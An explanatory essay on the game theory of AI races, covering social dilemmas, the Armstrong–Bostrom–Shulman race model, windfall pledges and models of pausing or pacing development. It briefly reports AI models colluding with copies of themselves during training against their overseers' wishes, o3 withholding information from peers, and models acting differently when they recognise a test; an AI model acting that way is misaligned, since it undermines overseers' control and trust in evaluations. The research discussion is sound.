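# Cooperation and competition among AI developers, and what a developer's disposition can change

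## Races, social dilemmas and three ways a developer's disposition could matter

Several companies and governments are building advanced AI systems at the same time. Each developer, whether a company, laboratory or state project, gains by being first. Each can also go faster by taking less care, such as by cutting safety testing short or releasing a system whose faults it does not yet understand. This kind of contest is an AI race. The people in it need not be reckless or greedy. If everyone running these projects sincerely wanted AI to turn out well for all of humanity, would the developers and their AI systems cooperate?

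Developers with good intentions may still rush a release. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new system nearly ready and must choose between three more months of testing and releasing at once. Even if both would rather see both test than see both rush, whether they rush depends largely on how much one of them would gain by rushing while the other tests.

### Two games

Game theorists study such choices by writing down what each party gets from every combination of actions. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no party would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, writes the equilibrium condition in a form equivalent to uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every party i and every alternative s′ᵢ open to it. Here uᵢ is party i's payoff, sᵢ is its own choice and s₋ᵢ is the choices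 of all the other parties.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with a bad equilibrium. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care too and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by rushing. Rushing gives A more in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get if both took care. This is a social dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Taking care is called cooperating, and rushing is called defecting. Baumann separates two motives for defecting, both present in the prisoner's dilemma: greed, which is the 2 extra points for exploiting a cooperator, and fear, which is the 1 point a party loses by cooperating with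 a defector.

In another version of this game, the other numbers stay the same, but a developer that rushes past a careful rival gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it expects a rushed system to do damage that it would suffer along with everyone else.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Greed no longer gives A a reason to rush, since 3 is more than 2, but fear still does. This is an assurance game (many textbooks call it the stag hunt), in which each party prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. It has two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both rushing, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will take care with probability p, then care is worth 3p to A on average and rushing is worth 1 + p, so care is better when p is above one half. In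 the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 4p for rushing, which is more than 3p at every value of p. The difference is 1 + p, so A gains more from rushing the more confident it is that B will take care.

If the two developers with a system nearly ready are in an assurance game, a telephone call may be enough to get both to test. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call an announcement in such a game self-committing. If B believes that A will test, B's best reply is to test, and that gives A a reason to do what it said. In the prisoner's dilemma the call changes nothing, because A would want B to believe that A will test for three months whether or not A meant to do it. A good part of the disagreement about AI races can be read as disagreement about how large the prize is for rushing past a careful rival.

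A disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way towards others, can also change the payoffs. If A is generous, it counts each point that B gets as worth w points to itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, A then values joint care at 3 + 3w, against 5 for rushing past B, so it returns B's care only when w is above two thirds. A developer that generous takes care whatever B does, so a selfish B can collect 5 points while A gets nothing. Other decent dispositions are harder to exploit. If A dislikes taking advantage of a careful rival enough to value that 5 at less than 3, it will still protect itself against a rival that rushes by rushing too. Two developers of this kind are in the assurance game, provided each knows what the other is like. Dafoe and colleagues describe how ignorance can leave both sides worse off even when their preferences are compatible. For example, two researchers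 would both be happy to work on the same problem, but one doesn't know what the other prefers and picks a different problem, so both lose.

### Three things called cooperation

The question of whether well-meaning developers produce a cooperative result is ambiguous, because "cooperation" can refer to three relationships. Developers cooperate with each other when, for example, they agree to test for longer or share what they learn about safety. AI systems cooperate with each other when agents, programs that make choices on someone's behalf, pass on information or keep a bargain. An AI system cooperates with people when it does what the people it works for want and deals fairly with the others it meets. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between an agent and the person it serves "vertical", and leave most of it to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people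 intend. They focus on "horizontal" coordination, among several parties whose wishes all count.

AI systems that cooperate with each other may not cooperate with the people in charge of them, and vice versa. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, discuss security incidents in which OpenAI's models helped each other during training runs, often making an individual copy somewhat less likely to complete its own task. The people in charge of the models would hardly have wanted this. Conversely, two agents that obey their owners perfectly may continue their owners' conflict.

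Whether cooperation is welcome depends on who takes part and whom it harms. Companies that agree on prices, for example, harm their customers. Software can also arrive at collusive prices without the companies agreeing to them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites earlier work by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which agents that learned from rewards settled on such prices although nobody had programmed them to.

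### Three routes from disposition to outcome

A developer's attitude to its rivals could change how much care it takes. A company that would see a rival's victory as a disaster has more reason to neglect safety than one that could accept coming second. This is the idea behind the phrase "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". A careful developer releases fewer dangerous faults, whether or not the AI system itself has a friendly character. But goodwill towards humanity can conflict with goodwill towards rivals. A developer may race because it means well, if it believes its rival is reckless or serves a hostile government. If it is right about the rival, racing may even be the better choice.

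A programmer's attitude could also carry over to the agent. A programmer here is anyone who codes, instructs or trains an agent that then acts without them. Instructions clearly have some effect. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared game strategies that language models produced when instructed to take an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other, while the aggressive ones cooperated with them less than 3% of the time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the aggressive strategies still cooperated with the cooperative ones 63% of the time, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

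A developer's disposition could also matter through the rewards it sets. Baumann points out that someone with full control over learning agents' rewards can give them a common interest by adding everyone else's reward to each agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent would then get 6 points if both take care, 5 if only one rushes and 2 if both rush. Developers of language models do not have such exact control over what their training produces. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that training gives models strategic dispositions that neither the developer nor the company deploying them explicitly chose. A kind programmer may therefore produce an unkind agent without noticing.

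A developer's willingness to bind itself could change what other developers do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise by A to test doesn't help, because B can still get 5 points by not testing. But if A can bind itself to test if and only if B tests, B gets 3 points for testing and 1 for not testing. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a single party usually finds a conditional commitment much harder to construct, and that most of those in use may need several parties to consent, as a contract does. One of their examples is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which each member US state promises its presidential electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states promise the same. A developer could word a promise to slow down in the same way. It would still need to find out whether its rivals were testing, and to convince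 them that it would keep its word.

Repeated dealings can partly substitute for a contract. Suppose that A and B face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that a single defection ends cooperation for good. A developer that defects then gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperation can hold if the chance of a further round is always at least one half. In a race that one developer can win outright, that chance may be lower.

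### Cooperative AI as a research field

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer DeepMind, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2020. They argued that AI research had given too much attention to games such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They estimated from a rough keyword count that about 10 to 15% of the citations of multi-agent research in machine-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with about 2% in economics papers. They proposed a field that would study four things cooperation needs: understanding of the other parties, communication, commitment, and institutions. Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld later added their own research agenda.

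The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from the funder Macroscopic Ventures, now funds much work of this kind. People from competing developers have had ties to it from the start. In 2021 it listed Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, among its prospective trustees. In June 2026 it announced a $10 million funding call with Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA.

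Researchers distinguish a capability to cooperate, which is what a system can do, from a propensity to cooperate, which is what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives "disposition" as another word for propensity. The distinction matters because many of the skills that help an agent cooperate can also be used against others. An agent that understands others well can deceive them well, and one that can make binding promises can also make binding threats.

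*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of one language model worked for twenty rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other copies held most of the pieces, and the sender lost nothing by passing one on. The instructions told every copy to cooperate and to maximise the group's revenue. Perfect play completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

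Yadav and colleagues automated half of the job to test whether o3 was unable or unwilling to do it. o3 reached 95% of the perfect score when software answered every request for information, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. It could evidently do its own tasks but failed to share information. The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is weaker. It answered 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary game, yet its score fell to 17% when software made the requests, which suggests that the automation itself changed its behaviour. These models are from 2025, and the researchers tested only eight, too few to show how capability and cooperation relate in general.

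A propensity can also weaken under mild pressure. In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) had seven models help one side in ten invented local disputes, such as those over a bike lane or the site of a shelter. The stronger models could argue a case forcefully and still report the other side's most serious concern. But when the user asked for the sharpest possible framing and brief caveats, the average score fell by 1.67 points on a five-point scale for preserving dissent. The pilot is small and another language model did the scoring, but scores fell for all seven models, though only slightly for one.

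A cooperative propensity is also not the same as altruism. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Others can exploit it as B exploits the generous A, so few people would deploy it. Motives matter too, because agents can help for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder compare two agents that each help a copy of themselves, one because it cares about the group and the other only because it and its copy share a goal. If the copy's reward conflicted with the agent's own, the first agent would be expected to keep helping and the second to stop. They also report that current models do not have very firm dispositions in this area, and that changing a task's framing or the role it suggests can alter their behaviour dramatically.

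In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli raises further doubts about testing models on the prisoner's dilemma. The game is probably in their training data, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Cooperation in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the model would act in a real negotiation.

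## How hostility between developers lowers safety: the basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a short mathematical model of the idea that hostility between developers makes them careless. Several later models of AI races extend or correct it. The phrase "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" comes from this paper, and the algebra shows what kind of friendliness the phrase refers to.

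### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

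The size of μ determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by taking risks. Going from total safety to no precautions always adds 1 point to a team's score. That is a small advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but a decisive one if they range from 0 to 0.1.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster.

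Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or, even without hatred, because the technology is so powerful that coming second would endanger a state's security. They presume that the United States would have run smaller risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But they expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter enemies, because losing would do little harm.

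### How much safety the teams give up

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. We can find s by considering what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

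The cut helps the team if it would otherwise have lost narrowly. Whatever score the best rival has, the probability that the team was less than ε behind is about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, because the team gets s on average if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival does. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ.

The cut hurts the team if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Its system is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

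s = μ/(en).

When μ is larger than en, the loss exceeds the gain even at full safety, so every team chooses s = 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2 and a 50% risk of disaster. If both teams started at full safety, a small cut of ε would add ε to a team's expected payoff by improving its chance of winning and subtract only ε/2 by raising the risk of disaster, so both would cut. The incentive to cut weakens as safety falls, because winning is worth less when disaster is more likely, and it disappears at s = 1/2. Each team then has an expected payoff of 0.25. Each would get 0.5 if both kept to full safety, so this is a social dilemma.

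Halving the enmity to 0.5 is just enough to bring the risk down to zero; at e = 0.6, the risk is still 17%. Adding teams raises the risk. Five teams with e = 1 choose s = 1/5 and face an 80% risk. The formula contains e and n only as a product, so halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as halving the number of teams.

### What the teams know about each other

Developers usually have some idea of how capable they are. If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams are less careful because they rarely win and so rarely suffer from their own carelessness, while a strong team is likely to win and has more to lose.

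If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, but its lead over the second team, Δ, limits how much safety it can choose. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The runner-up gains from this if the value of winning this way, s − Δ, is more than the value of losing, (1 − e)s. The leader prevents this by choosing s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2, the winner's system has an 80% chance of causing a disaster if enmity is at e = 1, and a 60% chance if e = 0.5.

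Armstrong and colleagues average these risks over all the capabilities the teams might have. With private information the overall risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as μ is below en − e + 1. With public information it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e, and a further term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), is added when μ is larger. At μ = 1 the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
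|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, five fairly friendly teams are at least as dangerous as two bitterly hostile ones. In every case, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team then can't tell that it is weak or that a rival is close.

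Whether public information is safer than private information depends on e and μ. Public information is much safer at low enmity. With e = 0.1 and μ = 1, two teams face a 10% risk if capabilities are public and 39% if they are private. As e approaches zero, the public risk also approaches zero, but the private risk falls only to one in three, because weak teams still lose almost nothing by being careless and a stronger team would rather win with moderate care than let a weaker, more careless team win.

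When capability matters more, secrecy becomes safer than openness. With μ = 4 and e = 1, two teams face a risk of 8% if their capabilities are private and 23% if they are public. When capabilities are private, the winner is careless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. When they are public, the winner can be careless even if both teams are strong, as long as their capabilities are close.

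These comparisons assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. In their simulations with enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information until the race became so decisive that a lead of 0.1 won about 65% of the time. Having no information was still at least as safe as having private information.

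They offer the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of dangerous secrecy. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned otherwise, it had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had built 4. The example fits only in part, since it shows a country building faster because it thought it was behind, but gives little evidence of whether that country neglected safety.

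Knowing how far a rival has got is also different from having its methods. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that each choose once what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. If they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Gan adds that real releases come late and leave out some research that developers keep private.

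### Friendly to whom?

"Friendly AI" was then a common name for AI with values compatible with human ones. Armstrong and colleagues mention research on it, but their model assumes only that skimping on precautions makes a disaster more likely. In "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", "friendly teams" means teams with little enmity towards each other, which lowers the risk only by leading them to take more care. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

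The model has no variable for the values a team gives its AI system or for how the team feels about humanity. A cruel team and a kind one with the same enmity e choose the same safety level s. A team that distrusts its rival out of concern for humanity also has a high e, so it skimps on safety as readily as a team that only wants glory.

The model isn't specific to AI. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant said that the same equations would describe a race for an easy way to bioengineer anything, or for a superweapon. A defender of the model admitted that it could fit many problems, but suspected that it fits AI more naturally than most.

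### When the assumptions change

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, so they don't show how much one friendly developer can achieve against a hostile one. For two teams with μ = 1 and no information, their method can also be used when one team has an enmity of 1 and the other an enmity of 0. The friendly team then takes full precautions, while the hostile team lowers its safety to about 0.82 and wins two thirds of the time. The overall risk is 12%, compared with 50% when both are hostile. The hostile team is more careful than it would be against an equally hostile rival because it wins more often and so has more to lose from carelessness.

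Gan finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less. When one developer slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way. One difference is that any developer in Gan's model can cause the catastrophe, whereas in the basic model only the winner can. Emery-Xu and colleagues made this change in their own version, so that the loser's precautions mattered too, and found that risk rose. Each side then benefits less from its own care, and the loser, often the weaker and more careless side, causes some of the damage.

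Teams could also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind more than autocracies, and find that a cautious state takes less care when its rival is reckless than when its rival is also cautious. So a developer with no ill will towards its rivals could still lower everyone's safety by taking disasters lightly.

The teams in the basic model choose a safety level once and cannot change it. A participant in *AI arms race* objected that a developer might greatly increase its precautions once its leaders believed their current work was dangerous. If so, learning about one's own progress might reduce the risk, contrary to what the model predicts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets developers observe and respond to each other over time, which can make restraint possible even if they are selfish.

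The teams in the basic model also can't wait until they know how to make the technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a race between states that have this option. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Competition can even make developers too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that companies may delay deploying AI so that their rivals try it first.

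The assumption that safety work slows a developer down is realistic for much of that work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Gan points out that safety research also needs the same chips as training stronger models. But some precautions help a developer at least as much as they slow it down. A participant in *AI arms race* argued that developers must solve certain safety problems just to make their systems useful. A team could take such precautions without lowering its score, so the race would give it no reason to skip them.

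Finally, the teams in the model can't make agreements. Bova and colleagues add the Windfall Clause, an agreement in which AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 each pledge half of such profits to causes that they value as highly as their own success. The loser then gets half as much as the winner, so both companies behave as if their enmity were 0.5, although their actual enmity hasn't changed. With μ = 1 and public information, the risk falls from 67% to 42%.

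Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by signing the pledge, especially when the race is most dangerous. The pledge could take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company is bound alone. Enforcement is harder, because a company that won the race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### More companies, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends this kind of one-move model to market structure. In the model, companies compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more companies,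 a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to be catastrophic.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding teams usually increases the risk. The one exception is when capability matters a lot and is private. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak and careless team. The reduction can be small. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

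Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size at which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the company that achieves it. Above that size, companies keep racing anyway. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that there is a 60% chance of a catastrophe that costs everyone 1. The winner can expect −0.2 and each loser −0.6. All of them would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would still rather win than lose. The basic model can't show this because it has no outcome in which nobody builds the AI.

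In an article about the work from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda gives the same reason for racing: a company that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing heavily in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may support regulation out of self-interest, since common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Self-interest is a possible explanation under the model, but sincere worry about a reckless rival could produce the same behaviour.

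Restricting companies' resources can make the outcome less safe in this model. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk when the number of companies is above the critical market size, but below that size it can make the outcome safer, because the companies spend some of the resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety before speed could also help, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful.

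A private company can have a similar effect if it convincingly commits to more safety. Its competitors should then slow down too, which can leave all the companies better off, including the one that committed.

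## When rival developers would slow down: models with a shared disaster

In the basic race model, teams cannot respond to each other. If developers can, even purely selfish ones may slow down, because a disaster that destroys the whole industry would destroy their own profits too. The more this fear restrains them, the less difference good intentions make.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and ask why such a pause is so hard to coordinate.

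### Where selfish developers stop

In the model, two developers advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a developer that has stopped can't start again. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Development carries a hazard, the rate at which a disaster may occur if none has occurred yet, and this rate depends on how advanced the leading technology is. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and they keep earning from what they have built.

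A developer that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some proportion, but also risks losing all of them. It therefore pays to continue as long as the proportional gain is larger than the hazard:

∂ ln π/∂t > λ,

where π is the developer's profit, t is how far its own technology has advanced and λ is the hazard.

This calculation holds the rival's technology fixed. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each developer sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard equals the gain. At that point, a developer whose rival had stopped would have no reason to continue. Each therefore knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither needs a contract or goodwill to stop.

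Competition can still push developers well past the point where they would otherwise stop. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, while progress raises the value of the market at a rate of 0.3. If the developers split the market evenly whoever is ahead, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If a lead wins customers, they can continue until it reaches 0.8.

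Under this stopping rule, each developer also ignores the harm its progress does to its rival's profits. Suppose a developer's profit grows at a rate of α = 0.5 with its own progress and shrinks at β = 0.25 with its rival's. Selfish developers stop when the hazard reaches 0.5. Both would do better by stopping together at 0.25, because their profits grow only at α − β when both advance. A developer that cared about its rival's losses would want to stop earlier.

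All this assumes that stopping removes the hazard. If existing systems stay dangerous after development ends, a developer can't escape the hazard by stopping, so its decision depends on how fast the hazard is rising. A high but steady hazard doesn't stop the race. Adding the same amount of hazard at every stage even prolongs the race, because developers that may well lose everything anyway have little left to protect.

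### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A real developer might not find out for some time that its rival has stopped. Until then, the rival loses ground, and the developer's continued work could still cause a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both developers would already prefer to stop together. The discount rate, which measures how much less a developer values later profits, is r = 0.1. The hazard is constant at λ = 1, so an endless race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. With the same α and β as before and each developer's current profit set to 1, stopping together is worth 10 to each developer. Racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74.

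Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα), which is 15 units of time here. With a delay that long, the news would arrive before the disaster only about one time in sixteen. Developers can tolerate such slow news because a joint stop is worth much more than a race. They need faster news if the hazard is lower or their own progress is more profitable.

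When news travels faster than this limit, both developers eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, so each may wait a while for the other to stop first. Faster news shortens the wait, because a developer then gains less by waiting.

The developers may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh call a developer that never stops "crazy", though one that refused to trust anybody else with the technology would behave in the same way. Rational developers have two ways to end the race. They can stop together at a known moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an average delay of two units of time, their formulas divide the example into three zones:

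| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational developers do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | They may stop together at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

In the middle zone, neither developer is willing to stop first, so the result depends on whether each expects the other to stop at the same moment. In the top zone, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to keep racing. If each developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the probability that two rational developers race forever is at most about 4%. The amounts of trust in the table are low only because racing is nearly suicidal in this example.

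More transparency can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose each developer gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, they can still stop together. Each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other stopped, but when news is slow, waiting for it prolongs the risk of disaster. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so both prefer to wait and they can no longer stop together.

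If the average delay falls below about 0.56 units, it makes sense for a developer to stop first, because a rational rival will quickly follow. At delays between 0.56 and 2.3 units, the only equilibrium is a race to disaster. In the example, this problem arises only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news doesn't remove the chance of stopping. Below about 5%, the developers race even if news is instant.

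A pause may also become harder to monitor the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two rival countries that stop advancing the AI frontier while their computing power continues to grow. The more it grows, the sooner a country that secretly resumed development would reach that frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. Cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one example, it can hold for almost 19 months.

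### Slowing down instead of stopping

Developers can usually slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers who can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, representing progress in safety research or in institutions' readiness for stronger AI. There is a risk of disaster only when the most advanced system is above the threshold.

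Pacing means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than is possible, so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two developers that start at the threshold pace by both moving at speed g. Their profits then grow at a rate of g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they both race and the hazard above the threshold is constant at λ, their profits grow faster, but they receive them only for as long as no disaster happens. Racing forever is worth

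1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

For example, let the discount rate r be 0.15, the net profit growth α − β be 0.10 and g be 0.5. These are the values to each developer:

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 |

The table compares joint outcomes, so it doesn't show whether a developer would slow down if its rival kept racing, or keep racing if its rival slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh find that the answer depends on two limits, which for a constant hazard are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

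Below the lower limit, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the limits, both are equilibria. Above the upper limit, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing does not. These results cover strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold.

The limits differ because a developer loses less profit growth when both slow down than when it slows down alone. When both developers slow from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own progress but gains (1 − g)β because its rival also slows down. A leader that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α.

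The lower limit in the example is 0.05, where the two columns of the table are equal. The upper limit depends on α itself. If α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, it is 0.15, so at a hazard of 0.10 the developers could end up either racing or pacing. If α = 0.15 and β = 0.05, net profit growth is the same but the upper limit is only 0.075, so at a hazard of 0.10 a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

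Between the limits, the developers face something close to an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by pacing until its rival catches up and then racing again. A developer that cares only about profit won't accept this 1.5% loss, but one that also cared about the people a disaster would hurt might accept it in return for a short period of safety. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if developers take any of society's losses into account.

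As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, selfish developers can keep each other from speeding up by threatening to race forever if either does. This threat is credible when the hazard is below the upper limit, and it can then sustain permanent pacing whenever both developers value pacing at least as much as racing.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because developers give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower limit falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Pacing is then worth 14.3, so it is better than racing even at a hazard of 0.03. A higher hazard also favours pacing, and so does patience if the hazard increases as capabilities move further ahead of safety.

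Developers that are already far above the threshold may find it too late to slow down. They would have to pause until safety work caught up, and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 0.10, two equally advanced developers in the example prefer a joint pause to racing only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years, assuming the rates are yearly.

### Progress behind closed doors

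Developers often have unreleased systems, so Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each advance stays hidden for a fixed time L before its developer deploys it. A developer that breaks an understanding to pace can then race unseen for that long. Even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out, the cheater keeps a lead of L(1 − g).

Pacing can withstand more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and the other numbers from the example, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 5.8 years at a hazard of 0.10, but only one year at 0.06. Below the lower limit of 0.05, pacing can't last no matter how short the lag is. At or above the upper limit of 0.15, a developer would pace even if it expected no punishment, so the length of the lag doesn't matter.

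In this version, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. This assumption leaves out accidents inside the company, which would make secret racing more dangerous for everyone, including the cheater.

A developer could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, because its rivals would then have less reason to suspect it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the company, such as the AI-testing nonprofit METR, could provide this assurance. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, greater openness never does harm in this model, because neither developer doubts that the other is rational.

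### The prize and the uncounted losses

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how far racing developers might be from the pace that would be best for all of them. Gan models the "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Three developers compete, and the first to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe would wipe out all three.

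When developers race in the model, each devotes 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule limits every developer to the same share, their joint profits are highest when that share is 0.06%. The takeoff then lasts 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

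Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgment. The results under the common rule follow from those inputs and several further assumptions, so none of these figures is a forecast.
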